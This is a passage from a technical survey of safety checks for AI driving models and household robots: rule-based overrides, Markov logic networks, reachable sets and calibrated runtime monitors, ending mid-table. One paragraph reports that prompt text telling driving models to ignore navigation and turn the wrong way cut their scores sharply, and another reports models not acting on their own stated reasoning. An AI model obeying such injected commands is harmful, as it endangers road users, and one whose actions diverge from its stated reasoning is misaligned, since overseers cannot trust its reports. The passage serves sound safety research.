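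A structured list of objects keeps more of this detail than a warning does. *Commit2Drive* puts facts such as "Traffic light: red, affects ego" into the prompt, where "ego" means the car itself. Colour and relevance are separate, so the list can also include a red light that does not apply to the car. The prompt also gives the position and motion of up to six objects within 40 metres and the time to collision with the vehicle ahead, but not the distance to the stop line.

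Commit2Drive takes its list of facts from the driving model's own vision system, so the list omits any traffic light that system misses. TLS-Assist uses a separate detection network, which may find a light the driving model missed, although glare on a shared camera can cause both to miss it.

Some earlier systems gave the language model only a written description of the scene. Shao and colleagues point out that such a model cannot recover an object the description omits. TLS-Assist also gives the model the images, but the text can then conflict with them.

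Experiments on general-purpose VLMs have had mixed results on whether models favour the text or the image when the two conflict. *Words or Vision* (2025) tested ten models and found that they relied too much on text that contradicted the image. In *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), two LLaVA models favoured the text, but InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL favoured the image.

*Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (Barua, Mahowald and Rudman, 2026) explains the disagreement by separating the strength of the evidence from the model's bias towards one source. Suppose the image of a distant lamp is blurred and favours green by only 3 to 1, while the sentence favours red by 50 to 1. With equal weight on both, the combined odds are about 17 to 1 for red. If the model gives the text only 60% of its proper weight, the odds are still 3.5 to 1 for red, since 50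 to the power 0.6 is about 10.5. A plain sentence can therefore override a blurred image even in a model that is biased towards images. This helps when the detector is right, but a false "green" can override the image just as easily.

### Informing the model or enforcing the rule

If the detector finds the right light and the relevance step chooses correctly, TLS-Assist ensures that the driving model receives a warning, but nothing in the design makes the car stop. Shao and colleagues even trained LMDrive to reject text instructions that are impossible to follow, such as changing lanes on a single-lane road. This is sensible protection against a confused passenger, but the model may also reject valid instructions.

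Shao and colleagues tested how well LMDrive used notices by adding them at hazardous moments on the benchmark routes. Red-light violations per kilometre fell from 0.92 to 0.50 in one version of the model and from 1.18 to 0.56 in another. Some of the remaining violations may have happened at lights without a notice, so these figures do not show how often the model ignored a notice.

A better way to measure the influence of text is to change it and keep the scene the same, because a model that always turns left will appear to follow any instruction to turn left. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave driving models two opposite instructions at the same spot, such as to turn left and to go straight on, both of which were possible. LMDrive carried out 12.24% of the individual instructions but never both in a pair. Across the six main systems tested in CARLA, 93.2% of successful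 runs were by a system that failed the opposite instruction.

Many of these tasks, such as parking in a numbered space, are harder than reacting to a red light, so the low success rates do not apply to TLS-Assist. An engineer could still use the method to test it by replaying one approach to a junction with a red message, a green message and no message, and checking whether the car's behaviour changes.

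When Hamid and colleagues inserted commands into the prompt to ignore the navigation and turn the wrong way, the driving scores of LMDrive and BEVDriver fell by more than 30 points on the shortest routes. Prompt text can evidently disrupt these models even though it does not reliably control them.

A model can also mention a warning in its written reasoning without acting on it. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), even the most consistent model failed to carry out at least one action from its own reasoning in half of the scenarios. Consistency varies considerably between models. Manalu and colleagues found that the path planned by one model, AutoVLA, matched the direction stated in its reasoning in 66 of 74 scenes on one dataset.

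Commit2Drive uses detections to partly enforce safety rules as well as to inform the model. The model chooses between stopping, slowing, keeping its speed and accelerating. If the list of detections includes a red light that affects the car, a program removes the last two options. But "slow" only requires losing more than 1 m/s over three seconds, so a car could drop from 50 to 45 km/h and still drive through the light. The model also learns to match its planned path to the chosen option, so a match isn't guaranteed. The two did not match in 1.8% of frames, compared with 83.5% for an earlier model, MindDrive. Because the car replans constantly, its actual motion still differed from the stated choice in 52.4% of frames.

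Cercola and colleagues steered their model's path generator with a constraint on the path itself, which penalised any movement beyond a safe stopping point. This cut collisions from 13 to none in 24 simulated scenes where the car had to brake for a stopped vehicle, and the extra calculation took 3.8 milliseconds. A real car would have to estimate the obstacle's position.

A rough calculation shows how much this difference matters. Suppose a driving model would run 10 of every 100 red lights on its own, and a detector finds 98% of red lights. If a correct warning makes the model stop in half of the cases where it would have driven on, it will still run about five of the 100. A perfect detector would barely change that number. If a detected red light physically prevented the car from crossing, the car would run only the lights that the detector missed and the model would have run anyway, about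 one in 500 if the detector and the model fail independently.

Enforcing a rule as a hard constraint also enforces the detector's false alarms. If a warning wrongly reports a red light, the model can still use the image and keep driving, but a hard constraint will make the car stop in the road. Logic checks that can override a driving model therefore need more reliable evidence than warnings do, including a better way to choose the relevant light than a majority vote.

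## Testing a proposed action against logical rules

A logic program can also test an action, such as "accelerate", against the rules after the driving model proposes it. The perception module fills in the predicates used in the test. An engineer can use the result to override the action while the car is driving, or to reward and penalise the model during training.

### How SafeAuto checks an action

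*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a check that can override a VLM trained to drive. The VLM first outputs its next action as text, such as "the car is slowing down to stop", and then predicts the car's speed and direction. The check runs between these two steps, so a corrected action can still influence the prediction.

SafeAuto uses *observed predicates*, whose values are given as input, and *action predicates*, whose values the program infers. The observed predicates cover the lights and signs that a YOLO detector finds, the car's recent motion, and the action the VLM proposed. The action predicates cover what the car should do, such as stop, keep its speed or turn left. The program picks the most probable combination of actions given the observed predicates. If this combination conflicts with the VLM's proposal, the program adds a sentence such as "The ego vehicle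 should stop" to the question and queries the VLM again.

The traffic rules come from the California Driver Handbook. Zhang, Yang and colleagues prompted a language model to extract each rule and rewrite it in logic. The prompt excluded anything the handbook only permits, which would leave out the permission to turn right on red. For one of their two datasets they ended up with 35 rules, but only ten of these are traffic law:

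| Kind of rule | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic law | 10 | "no left turn" sign → do not turn left |
| Continue the recent motion | 9 | the car has been slowing → slow down or stop |
| Follow the VLM's proposal | 16 | the VLM proposes accelerating → accelerate |

The red-light rule has the highest weight of the 35 rules, but a car that holds its speed through a red light satisfies it. The rule forbids accelerating, passing on the left and, oddly, yielding. In the other dataset, the red-light rule forbids only driving fast.

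A rule for stopping at red lights would require the car to stop for every red light in view, because SafeAuto has no predicate for whether a light governs the car's lane or how far away it is.

### From weights to probabilities

SafeAuto's rules can contradict each other. If the VLM proposes accelerating towards a red light, one rule calls for accelerating and another forbids it. SafeAuto resolves such conflicts with a Markov logic network, a method from Richardson and Domingos's *Markov Logic Networks* (2006). In ordinary logic, a situation that breaks even one rule is impossible. In a Markov logic network it is only less probable, and each rule has a weight that determines how much less. The probability of an action is:

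*P*(action) = exp(*sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies*) / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the same exponential over all possible actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the car can only stop or accelerate, and there are two rules. "Red implies stop" has weight 3, and "follow the VLM's proposal", which here is to accelerate, has weight 1.5. (These weights are invented for the example.)

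| Red light detected? | Action | Weights satisfied | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | stop | 3 | 20.1 | 0.82 |
| yes | accelerate | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.18 |
| no | stop | 3 | 20.1 | 0.18 |
| no | accelerate | 3 + 1.5 | 90.0 | 0.82 |

If the detector misses the red light, both actions satisfy "red implies stop" vacuously. The rule then adds 3 to both totals and leaves the difference between them unchanged, so the VLM's proposal determines which action is chosen.

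Raising the red-light rule's weight does not help when the detector misses the light. *Quantified Markov Logic Networks* (2018) defines a hard constraint as a rule with infinite weight. Giving the red-light rule infinite weight would raise the probability of stopping from 0.82 to 1 when the detector finds the light, but leave it at 0.18 when the detector misses it.

If the red-light rule has a finite weight, other rules can outweigh it even when the detector works. Suppose a third rule, with weight 2, calls for a car that has been accelerating to keep its speed or continue accelerating. SafeAuto has a rule of this form. Accelerating now has a total weight of 3.5 and stopping has 3, so the probability of stopping at a detected red light falls to 0.38. To prevent this, the red-light rule must outweigh all the rules that could oppose it combined.

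Weighted rules are more useful when the law contradicts itself. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, but Richardson and Domingos point out that their networks can still give useful results. The car that is waiting behind a school bus when an ambulance arrives would follow whichever rule had the greater weight. Weighted rules resemble the rulebook described earlier, except that several rules with small weights can together outweigh one with a large weight.

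The weights do not account for an unreliable detector, because SafeAuto enters each observed predicate as true or false. An engineer could enter the detector's confidence instead. If the detector gives a 60% chance that the light is red, the probability of stopping in the two-rule example is 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 × 0.18, or 0.56. But choosing the more probable action ignores that running a red light is much worse than stopping unnecessarily. If it is 20 times worse, the car should stop whenever the chance of a red light exceeds about 5%.

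### How much the rules contributed

Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested SafeAuto on 2,123 examples from BDD-X, a collection of driving videos with written descriptions of what the car did and why, and 685 from DriveLM, which contains multiple-choice questions about speed and steering. SafeAuto chose the right behaviour on DriveLM 74.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best earlier system, DriveLM-Agent. On BDD-X, its descriptions scored 337 on a measure of similarity to the human wording, compared with 261 for the earlier system RAGDriver.

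The logic is only one of three additions that SafeAuto makes to an ordinary VLM. Another is a training method that improves its predictions of numbers, and the third is a search that adds similar past drives to the prompt. Here is what each contributed:

| System | BDD-X: right action | BDD-X: rule violations | DriveLM: right action | DriveLM: rule violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VLM | 61.8% | 11.64% | 60.6% | 1.03% |
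| + number training | 61.9% | 8.44% | 63.2% | 1.46% |
| + search | 91.0% | 5.90% | 74.0% | 1.03% |
| + rules | 92.2% | 4.50% | 74.6% | 0.75% |

The search produced most of the gain in accuracy, and the rules added about one percentage point or less. The rules did more to reduce violations, which fell by about a quarter on both datasets. That is about 30 fewer violations on BDD-X but only about two fewer on DriveLM.

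The predicates helped the search more than they helped the rules. Accuracy on BDD-X was about 60% when the search ran without them, no better than the ordinary VLM, and rose to 91% when the search used them. However, the predicates include the car's recent motion as well as lights and signs, so the gain does not show how much the detector contributed.

After a check against the rules, 4.5% of actions still break one. One explanation is that other rules with enough combined weight can override a traffic rule. Another is that the VLM can fail to follow the written instruction to stop, just as driving models sometimes failed to follow the warnings in the previous section. The count seems to use SafeAuto's own rules, in which case it also leaves out any car that held its speed through a red light.

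Rules alone are not enough to drive a car, because traffic law excludes some actions but usually permits several. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues removed the VLM's proposals from the network, it chose the right action only 50% of the time on BDD-X and 39% on DriveLM.

### What to do with a rejected action

SafeAuto's traffic rules cover lights and signs but not other road users, and its detector uses only a single frame. *GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adds predicates such as "a cyclist ahead is approaching" and weighted rules that use the last four time steps. The researchers tested it on videos of accidents involving pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. They used GPT-4o to judge from each model's written answer whether an accident would have followed.

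One driving model had an accident rate of 64.1% with no check, 56.1% with SafeAuto and 35.6% with GuardAD. SafeAuto cut accidents that involved breaking a traffic rule by more than half, but it cut accidents caused by someone's sudden movement by only a tenth. GuardAD cut accidents caused by sudden movements by two thirds.

Zhang, Yue and colleagues also compared ways of handling an action that breaks a rule:

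| Response | Accident rate | Quality of answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 64.1% | 42.4 |
| Force the car to stop or slow down | 28.7% | 38.2 |
| Remove forbidden actions and take the model's next choice | 40.3% | 51.2 |
| Explain the rule and ask the model again | 35.6% | 52.2 |

Forcing the car to stop prevented the most accidents but gave worse answers than having no check. The test also favours stopping, because every video shows an accident.

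Asking again gave the best answers, but it adds time. The average decision took 1.77 seconds with GuardAD and 1.36 seconds without it, so GuardAD, like DriveReg, is too slow for emergencies.

### Strict rules for a household robot

A household robot can usually stop without endangering anyone, so a strict check causes fewer problems for it than for a car. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes such a check for robots that plan with a VLM. Turning on a microwave is safe if it contains food but dangerous if it contains a fork, so RoboSafe writes new predicates for each action. A second VLM lists the visible objects and their properties, looks up three similar cases and writes short tests in Python, such as whether the robot is holding a knife. The program blocks the action if any test finds a danger. LabGuard's monitors also block actions, but they use checks that programmers wrote in advance.

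RoboSafe also infers conditions on the order and timing of steps. For example, the robot may have to turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on. If the robot breaks such a condition, the program inserts the missing step and then returns to the original plan.

The tests used three robot planners in a simulated home, all running on GPT-4o. These are the averages:

| Check | Dangerous instructions carried out | Safe tasks completed |
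|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules written by people | 66.2% | 91.2% |
| ThinkSafe: a model judges each action | 7.6% | 24.1% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% |

ThinkSafe did nearly as well as RoboSafe on dangerous instructions, but it also blocked so many harmless actions that the robots completed only a quarter of their safe tasks. The test needs safe tasks as well as dangerous instructions because a check that blocked everything would score a perfect 0% in the middle column.

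Strict rules are prone to blocking safe actions because their false alarms add up. Suppose a robot takes ten actions, the program runs three tests before each, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block across the 30 tests is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%.

Long tasks were much harder. Without a check, the robots produced a safe plan for only 10% of tasks that depended on order and timing. RoboSafe raised this to 36.7%. ThinkSafe lowered it to 6%, probably because wrongly blocking one action can ruin a long task.

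RoboSafe uses the same VLM to describe the scene and to write the tests. If the VLM fails to detect the fork in the microwave, the test for metal objects will pass. RoboSafe also saves any test that runs without an error as an example for later use. Such a test can still check for the wrong thing, so a mistake could spread to later tasks.

### Using the verdict as a training reward

Dagda and colleagues use the logic program's verdict while the driving model is still learning. Their VLA first learns to imitate about 20,000 images' worth of driving by an automated expert in the CARLA simulator. It then practises with feedback from the rules:

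1. A VLM fills in the predicates from the camera image. It is frozen, meaning that training does not change it, so the VLA can't earn a better score by altering the description of the scene.
2. A logic program called PyReason works out which rules apply and what thresholds they set.
3. The program samples four slightly different combinations of throttle and steering from the VLA.
4. A bicycle model, which simplifies the car to one front wheel and one rear wheel, projects the car's motion for each combination.
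5. The program scores the four results, and training makes the better ones more likely.

The projection gives a single path for each action, unlike a reachable set, which contains every position the car could get to.

The three rules come from the UK Highway Code. The speed rule takes the lowest of the four thresholds mentioned earlier:

*desired speed* = min(*layout limit*, *road-user limit*, *weather limit*, *visibility limit*)

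The distance rule multiplies a base stopping distance by the largest of four factors:

*safe distance* = *base distance* × max(*traffic*, *visibility*, *road*, *vehicle*)

Suppose the base distance is 25 metres, poor visibility has a factor of 1.5 and a wet road has a factor of 2. When both apply, the car needs 50 metres, because only the largest factor counts. It would need the same distance on a wet road with good visibility. Multiplying the factors would give 75 metres, which seems more sensible if the driver both sees the hazard late and brakes poorly.

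The yielding rule requires the car to begin slowing down when people are crossing, or waiting to cross, a road it is turning into, and at certain marked crossings. None of the three rules tests whether the car stops for a red light.

If *n* rules apply, the reward for an action is:

*reward* = (*rules kept* − *rules broken*) / *n* + 0.05 × *rules kept* / *n* − (*difference from the expert's action*)²

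Suppose three rules apply, and the expert used a throttle of 0.6 where the car should have yielded. Copying the expert follows two rules and breaks one, which gives a reward of 0.37. Reducing the throttle to 0.1 follows all three rules but incurs a penalty of 0.25 for departing from the expert, which gives a reward of 0.80. Training will therefore favour yielding.

This reward is also a kind of weighting, and it has the strange side effect of penalizing a failure to yield to a pedestrian less in a complicated scene than in a simple one. Breaking a rule lowers the reward by 2.05 if no other rule applies, but by only 0.68 if three apply.

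The logic program that Dagda and colleagues use can also treat a statement as unknown. *PyReason* (Aditya, Mukherji and colleagues, 2023) gives each statement an interval instead of a plain true or false. True is [1, 1], false is [0, 0], and unknown is [0, 1]. A statement starts as unknown unless someone supplies a value, and it becomes unknown again if the evidence contradicts itself. Cases like the dimmed light in Dallas need this third value. However, Dagda and colleagues' VLM has to answer true or false, so when a van hides a crossing, the VLM is likely to answer that there is no pedestrian.

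### What the pass rate measures

Training with the rules raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6% in the best of three versions. The results for each rule use a score from −1 (always broken) to +1 (always kept), and they vary much more:

| Rule | After imitation only | After training with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Following distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Yielding | −1.00 | 1.00 |

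Before this training, the VLA passed 92.9% of checks overall but failed every check that required it to yield. Those checks could have made up at most about 7% of the total, so an engineer who looked only at the overall pass rate would have missed the most dangerous fault.

Yielding then rose from 0% to 100%, but the check requires only that the car begin to slow down. A car that slows from 50 to 48 km/h and then hits the pedestrian could pass it.

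Following distance remained difficult, and the car passed about 90% of the checks in which the rule applied. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the movements of other vehicles, which the car does not control. The pass-or-fail score may also contribute. If a car is ten metres too close, braking at 3 m/s² for one second widens the gap by only about 1.5 metres compared with coasting. All four of the VLA's sampled actions then fail, and the rule scores the one that brakes no higher than the others. A robustness value would reward any action that widened the gap.

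Because the same VLM supplies the predicates for both training and testing, its mistakes can also train the VLA to drive badly. If the VLM regularly mistakes road markings for a zebra crossing with people waiting, the VLA will learn to brake for road markings, and the test will count this as good driving. Dagda and colleagues report no error rate for the VLM's predicates, although CARLA could have supplied the true state of each scene.

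Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%, but the researchers describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather. The VLM may therefore have mislabelled wet roads as icy. The bicycle model also ignores tyre slip, the main reason to slow down on ice.

The tests were also offline. The VLA predicted five steps from each recorded image, but its actions never affected which image came next. The reward does not include reaching the destination, and an offline test can't show whether the car would get there. The version that followed the rules best also braked the most. When driving straight, it braked 38.7% of the time, compared with about 30% for the other two versions trained with the rules. The extra braking may be sensible caution, or it may hold up traffic.

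It is unclear how much of the improvement came from each rule. When Dagda and colleagues removed the yielding rule from the reward, yielding violations rose from 0% to 6.1%, which they take as evidence that the model learns a separate behaviour from each rule. But yielding violations also rose to 5.4% when they removed the speed rule and to 4.4% when they removed the distance rule, even though the yielding rule was still there. They did not test a version trained with the imitation penalty and no rules, which would have shown what the extra practice achieved alone.

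### Blocking an action or training the model

A reward does not prevent the car from breaking a rule on the road. Dagda and colleagues' best model still failed 2.4% of its checks, and nothing in the design would stop the actions that failed. A blocking check can stop them if its predicates are correct. It also lets an engineer change a rule without retraining the driving model, which matters when a car crosses from Texas into a state with a different school-bus law.

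A model trained with the rules needs no extra time to consult them while driving. During training, a simulator can provide the true values of the predicates, which a camera cannot do on the road. Training also reduces how often a blocking check has to intervene, which helps because each intervention interrupts a plan. For example, a check might forbid a car to accelerate when it is already halfway across a junction.

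The two methods work well together if they use different sources of evidence. An engineer could train the model on the simulator's true predicates, then use a separate detector to supply the predicates for a strict check in the car. Using one VLM for both would be much less useful, because the model would have learned to satisfy that VLM's predicates, including the wrong ones.

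## Checking distance and time when perception is uncertain

A strict check is only useful if it finishes while the car can still act on the result. The time available depends on the car's speed, its distance from the line and the delay in its software. The car has to use its sensors to estimate this distance, and the estimate may be wrong.

### Stopping at a yellow light

A car covers some distance before its brakes act and some more while it is braking:

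*stopping distance* = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before braking starts, and *a* is the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, with moderate braking of 3 m/s², the vehicle travels 32 metres while braking. A half-second delay increases the total to 39 metres, and a two-second delay, as with a slow VLM, increases it to 60 metres.

Suppose the light stays yellow for three seconds. A car that keeps its speed covers 42 metres in that time. With the half-second delay, the car always has a lawful option, because it can stop if it is at least 39 metres from the line when the light turns yellow, and can reach the line before red if it is within 42 metres. With the two-second delay, the car needs 60 metres to stop, so if it is between 42 and 60 metres from the line, it can neither stop in time nor reach the line before red.

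Traffic engineers call this stretch a dilemma zone. *VISTA-DZ* (2026) traces the idea to 1960 and contrasts it with a 1978 definition, the stretch where between 10% and 90% of drivers choose to stop. The 1978 definition describes human hesitation, but the 1960 one follows from physics, so slow software can create a dilemma zone at a junction where an alert driver would have none.

The longest delay that avoids the zone is the length of the yellow minus *v*/(2*a*). German yellows usually last three seconds where the limit is 50 km/h, four at 60 and five at 70, according to Auto-Medienportal, a German motoring news service. With braking of 3 m/s², this gives:

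| Speed | Distance covered during yellow | Stopping distance, 0.5 s delay | Stopping distance, 2 s delay | Longest safe delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 42 m | 39 m | 60 m | 0.7 s |
| 60 km/h | 67 m | 55 m | 80 m | 1.2 s |
| 70 km/h | 97 m | 73 m | 102 m | 1.8 s |

The slow system does worst at the lowest speed because the yellow light is shortest at that speed. Braking at 6 m/s² would shrink its 18-metre gap to about two metres but risk a rear-end collision. On a slippery road where the car can brake at only 2 m/s², there is a gap of more than six metres at 50 km/h even if it reacts instantly.

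Human drivers have the same problem when the yellow is badly timed. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Yellow Change Intervals* warns that too short a yellow makes people run red lights unintentionally, while too long a yellow encourages them to treat it as green. It reports that proper timing reduces red-light running by 36–50%. The timing allows for a human driver's reaction time, but not for software that reacts more slowly.

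The size of the zone also depends on the rule. The calculation above assumes the car only has to reach the line before the light turns red, but the 1960 definition requires it to clear the whole junction. If the junction is 15 metres across and the car is 5 metres long, the car must start within 22 metres of the line to clear it in time. Under this rule, even the fast system has a 17-metre dilemma zone.

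Errors in the distance estimate matter too. With the half-second delay, the range in which the car can either stop before the line or cross it before the light turns red is only about three metres wide. A car that is 43 metres from the line but estimates 40 will drive on and cross about a tenth of a second after the light turns red. An average error of 2.5 metres, like that of Sudhakar and colleagues' VLA, is nearly as large as the whole range.

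German law in principle requires drivers to stop at yellow, but penalises them only if they could still have braked safely. An engineer might write this as "always ((yellow and able to stop) → not crossing)". But "able to stop" depends on the delay before braking starts, and if the engineer uses the car's own two-second delay, the rule no longer applies to any car within 60 metres of the line. Slower software would then make the car appear to comply more often, because the formula is vacuously satisfied whenever the car is unable to stop. The formula should use a competent driver's delay instead.

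The simplest way to deal with slow software is to decide before the light changes. While the light is green, a program can keep updating the point past which the car should continue if the light turns yellow. When the light turns yellow, the car only has to detect the colour, which TLS-Assist's networks do in 26 milliseconds.

Deciding whether to stop or go at a traffic light is easy once the inputs are right. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe on 40 simulated approaches to a traffic light, each run three times. It chose correctly every time, but failed on eight of the 13 other skills tested. The researchers bypassed its perception module and supplied the true states of the surrounding objects, so the result shows little about how it would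 perform if given a wrong distance.

### Every position the car could reach

Responding to a yellow light on an empty road takes one calculation. In traffic, the car also has to avoid other vehicles, and an instruction such as "slow down" allows many possible paths. A reachable set accounts for all of them because it contains every position and speed the car could have at a given moment.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h can brake or accelerate at up to 6 m/s². After one second it will be between 10.9 and 16.9 metres ahead, and after two seconds between 15.8 and 39.8. If a lorry is standing 30 metres ahead, the program deletes every position beyond 30 metres, then checks whether any positions remain for the proposed action. "Accelerate" puts the car at least 28.2 metres ahead after two seconds, so a few positions remain. By 2.2 seconds none do, and the program rejects the action. It keeps "decelerate"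 because the car can stop in 16 metres.

*SanDRA* uses reachable sets to check a language model's decisions:

1. A program describes the road, the car and nearby vehicles in text.
2. GPT-4o ranks three pairs of actions, such as "accelerate, move to the right lane".
3. Another program translates each pair into temporal logic. "Accelerate" becomes "always, acceleration above 0.2 m/s²", and "right lane" becomes "eventually, always in the right lane".
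4. It adds the formulas for the traffic rules, computes the reachable sets and accepts the first pair whose set never becomes empty within a fixed period.
5. If every pair fails, the car follows a fail-safe plan, such as braking to a standstill.

In one example, a car approaches a German junction at 28 km/h and the user has asked it to drive faster. GPT-4o's first choice is to accelerate into the right lane. This fails because of a vehicle ahead, which leaves the car with no safe states it can reach after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, to keep the speed and change lanes, also fails. The third, to slow down in the current lane, avoids collisions but breaks the traffic rules. The car is so close to the vehicle ahead that it would have to brake hard to restore a safe distance, and another rule forbids braking hard without good reason. The fail-safe plan then stops the car.

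SanDRA's sets are slightly too large because the program replaces the car with a simpler model that can do everything the car can and a little more. An empty set therefore proves that the action is impossible, but a non-empty set shows only that a path may exist, and a planner still has to look for one.

The result also depends on what the program expects other drivers to do. It can use their most likely path, or every movement that its assumptions allow. The researchers compared the two on a simulated highway, along with DiLu, an earlier system that has no such check. These are the results for the hardest setting, four lanes of dense traffic, with 30 runs of 30 time steps for each system:

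| System | Runs without a collision | Steps without a collision or a broken rule | Distance travelled | Steps under the fail-safe plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 of 30 | 95 m | – |
| SanDRA, likely paths | 73.3% | 10.9 | 94 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, likely paths and traffic rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, all allowed movements | 100% | 14.1 | 89 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, all allowed movements and traffic rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70 m | 26.9% |

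Accounting for every allowed movement eliminated the collisions. Adding the traffic rules made the car obey them more often, but it still broke at least one rule in about a third of the steps. Many runs began with the car already too close to the one in front, so it had to brake first. Each run lasted only six seconds, so the 100% result covers three minutes of driving in total.

On recorded city traffic, at least one of GPT-4o's top three choices passed the check in 99.8% of cases on average. For these recordings, the check left out the traffic rules because many of the human drivers had broken them.

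GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to respond, while the safety check took 0.033 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 77 metres in 5.56 seconds. In the highway tests, the car chose a new action every 0.2 seconds, so the simulation must have waited for the model. Checking all 12 possible pairs in random order, without a language model, was faster than waiting for GPT-4o. The check provides the safety, and the model helps choose a sensible action among the safe ones.

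SanDRA takes the predicted positions of all obstacles as given, and its tests used no camera. If a camera misplaces a lorry by up to two metres, an engineer can allow for the error by deleting two more metres of the reachable set. If the camera misses the lorry entirely, the program deletes nothing for it, and the larger set makes the situation look safer than it is.

The guarantee also holds only when drivers behave as assumed. On a test track, Liu and colleagues ran Autoware in a real car among virtual traffic. The car entered a junction on green, braked when another vehicle ran the red light, and hit it. A program that assumes cross traffic will stop at red would exclude that vehicle's path in advance. In simulation, Autoware made the opposite mistake and stopped in the middle of a left turn on green, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights and expected a car facing red to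 keep coming.

### Subtracting the error from the margin

A reachable set shows whether an action is possible. A robustness value shows how much room for error it leaves. Temporal logic builds this number up from the predicates:

- For "and" and "always", take the smallest value.
- For "or" and "eventually", take the largest.
- For "not", reverse the sign.

Suppose a car stops at a red light, and the camera estimates its distance from the line as 12, 6 and then 3 metres. The robustness of the rule "always behind the line" is the smallest of these, +3. If each estimate could be up to 2.5 metres too high, subtracting 2.5 gives +0.5, so the car is behind the line even in the worst case. If the estimates could be up to 4 metres too high, the worst case is −1. The true value could be −1 or higher, so the car may or may not have crossed the line, and the verdict should be "uncertain".

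One subtraction is enough for a formula of any length, because taking the smallest or largest of several numbers never magnifies an error. If no input is more than 2.5 metres too high, neither is the result. Hoxha and colleagues rely on this property to check many formulas with a single set of error margins.

Subtracting a margin for distance error does not protect against a missed red light. "Red → not crossing" means "not red, or not crossing", so its robustness is the larger of two values. Suppose the light is red and the car is two metres over the line, which gives −2, but the detector scores "not red" at +0.9. The robustness is then +0.9 and the rule passes, however large the distance margin is. The engineer needs a separate margin for colour, and has to scale the two values to make them comparable, since one is in metres and the other is a confidence score.

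### Finding the right margin

An average error is too small to use as a margin, because individual errors often exceed it. Conformal calibration derives a margin from test data without assuming that the errors follow a particular distribution.

Suppose an engineer picks 99 junctions at random from the area where the car will drive and measures the true position of each stop line. The car approaches each junction once, and the engineer records the largest amount by which it overestimated the distance. These 99 numbers are the scores. For an error rate *α* of 5%, the engineer sorts them from smallest to largest and takes the one in position:

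*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*) = 100 × 0.95 = 95

If *k* is not a whole number, it is rounded up. If the 95th smallest score is four metres, the margin is four metres. When the car approaches a 100th junction, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 95 of those places, it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the original scores, so the margin is large enough with a probability of at least 95%.

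Stronger guarantees need much more data. Guaranteeing an error rate of 5% requires at least 19 scores, 0.1% requires 999, and one in a million requires 999,999. The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 junctions the engineer might have picked. For any particular set, the true figure is typically a couple of percentage points higher or lower.

The counting argument works only if the new approach is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that swapping it with any of them would make no statistical difference. In a new city, the lamps, road markings and weather may differ, and larger errors may be common. The car would still subtract four metres, and the calculation would not show if that margin now failed 20% of the time. Hoxha and colleagues drew their calibration and test scenes at random from one collection, and point to more cautious versions of the method for changes of region or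 weather.

Frames from a single video are not exchangeable with frames from a new drive. At 20 frames per second, 99 frames cover about five seconds of one approach to one junction. If the sun is low in one frame, it is low in all of them, so the 99 scores provide only about one independent piece of evidence. Scoring each drive once, by its worst frame, avoids treating these related frames as independent.

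The wording of the guarantee makes a large difference in practice. Hoxha and colleagues tested their monitors on 567 traffic scenes from Waymo's public data, each 8.8 seconds long, with an error rate of 10%. The monitors received small top-down drawings of the traffic instead of camera images, which makes the task easier. One of the rules required the space in front of the car to have stayed clear over the last few time steps. It was true throughout the test scenes, so an ideal monitor would always have answered "safe":

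| Guarantee | Time covered by the rule | Margin | Moments certified as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds at one random moment | 0.1 s | 0.81 | 98.1% |
| Holds at one random moment | 0.4 s | 0.82 | 96.9% |
| Holds at one random moment | 1.6 s | 1.91 | 85.5% |
| Holds throughout the scene | 0.4 s | 6.36 | 64.1% |

These figures are for a monitor that directly predicts the smallest clearance over the whole period. A simpler monitor predicts the current clearance and stores earlier predictions. It needed larger margins in the first three rows but a smaller one, 4.27, for the guarantee that covers the whole scene.

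A car needs the guarantee to hold for the whole scene, because a single wrong verdict can cause a crash. But this guarantee makes the monitor return "uncertain" about a third of the time even when nothing is wrong.

A guarantee for a random moment can also hold when errors are common in unsafe moments, where they matter most. Another rule was true 96% of the time. The same monitor certified 85% of all moments as safe, and 98.5% of those verdicts were correct. But it certified 31.9% of the unsafe moments as safe. The guarantee still held because these mistakes made up little more than 1% of all moments. An engineer should therefore also ask for the error rate among unsafe moments, and calibrate separately for conditions such as night or rain.

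### Comparing images with a reference

Some predicates, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding an object, can't be defined by a single physical distance. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, use reference images instead. An engineer supplies one or more images of the condition, such as an empty gripper. A vision model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. At each time step, the monitor measures the distance from the current camera image's embedding to the nearest reference embedding. The predicate is true if that distance is below a threshold.

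In their example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, and the threshold is 0.409:

| Frame | Distance from the nearest reference | Robustness (threshold minus distance) |
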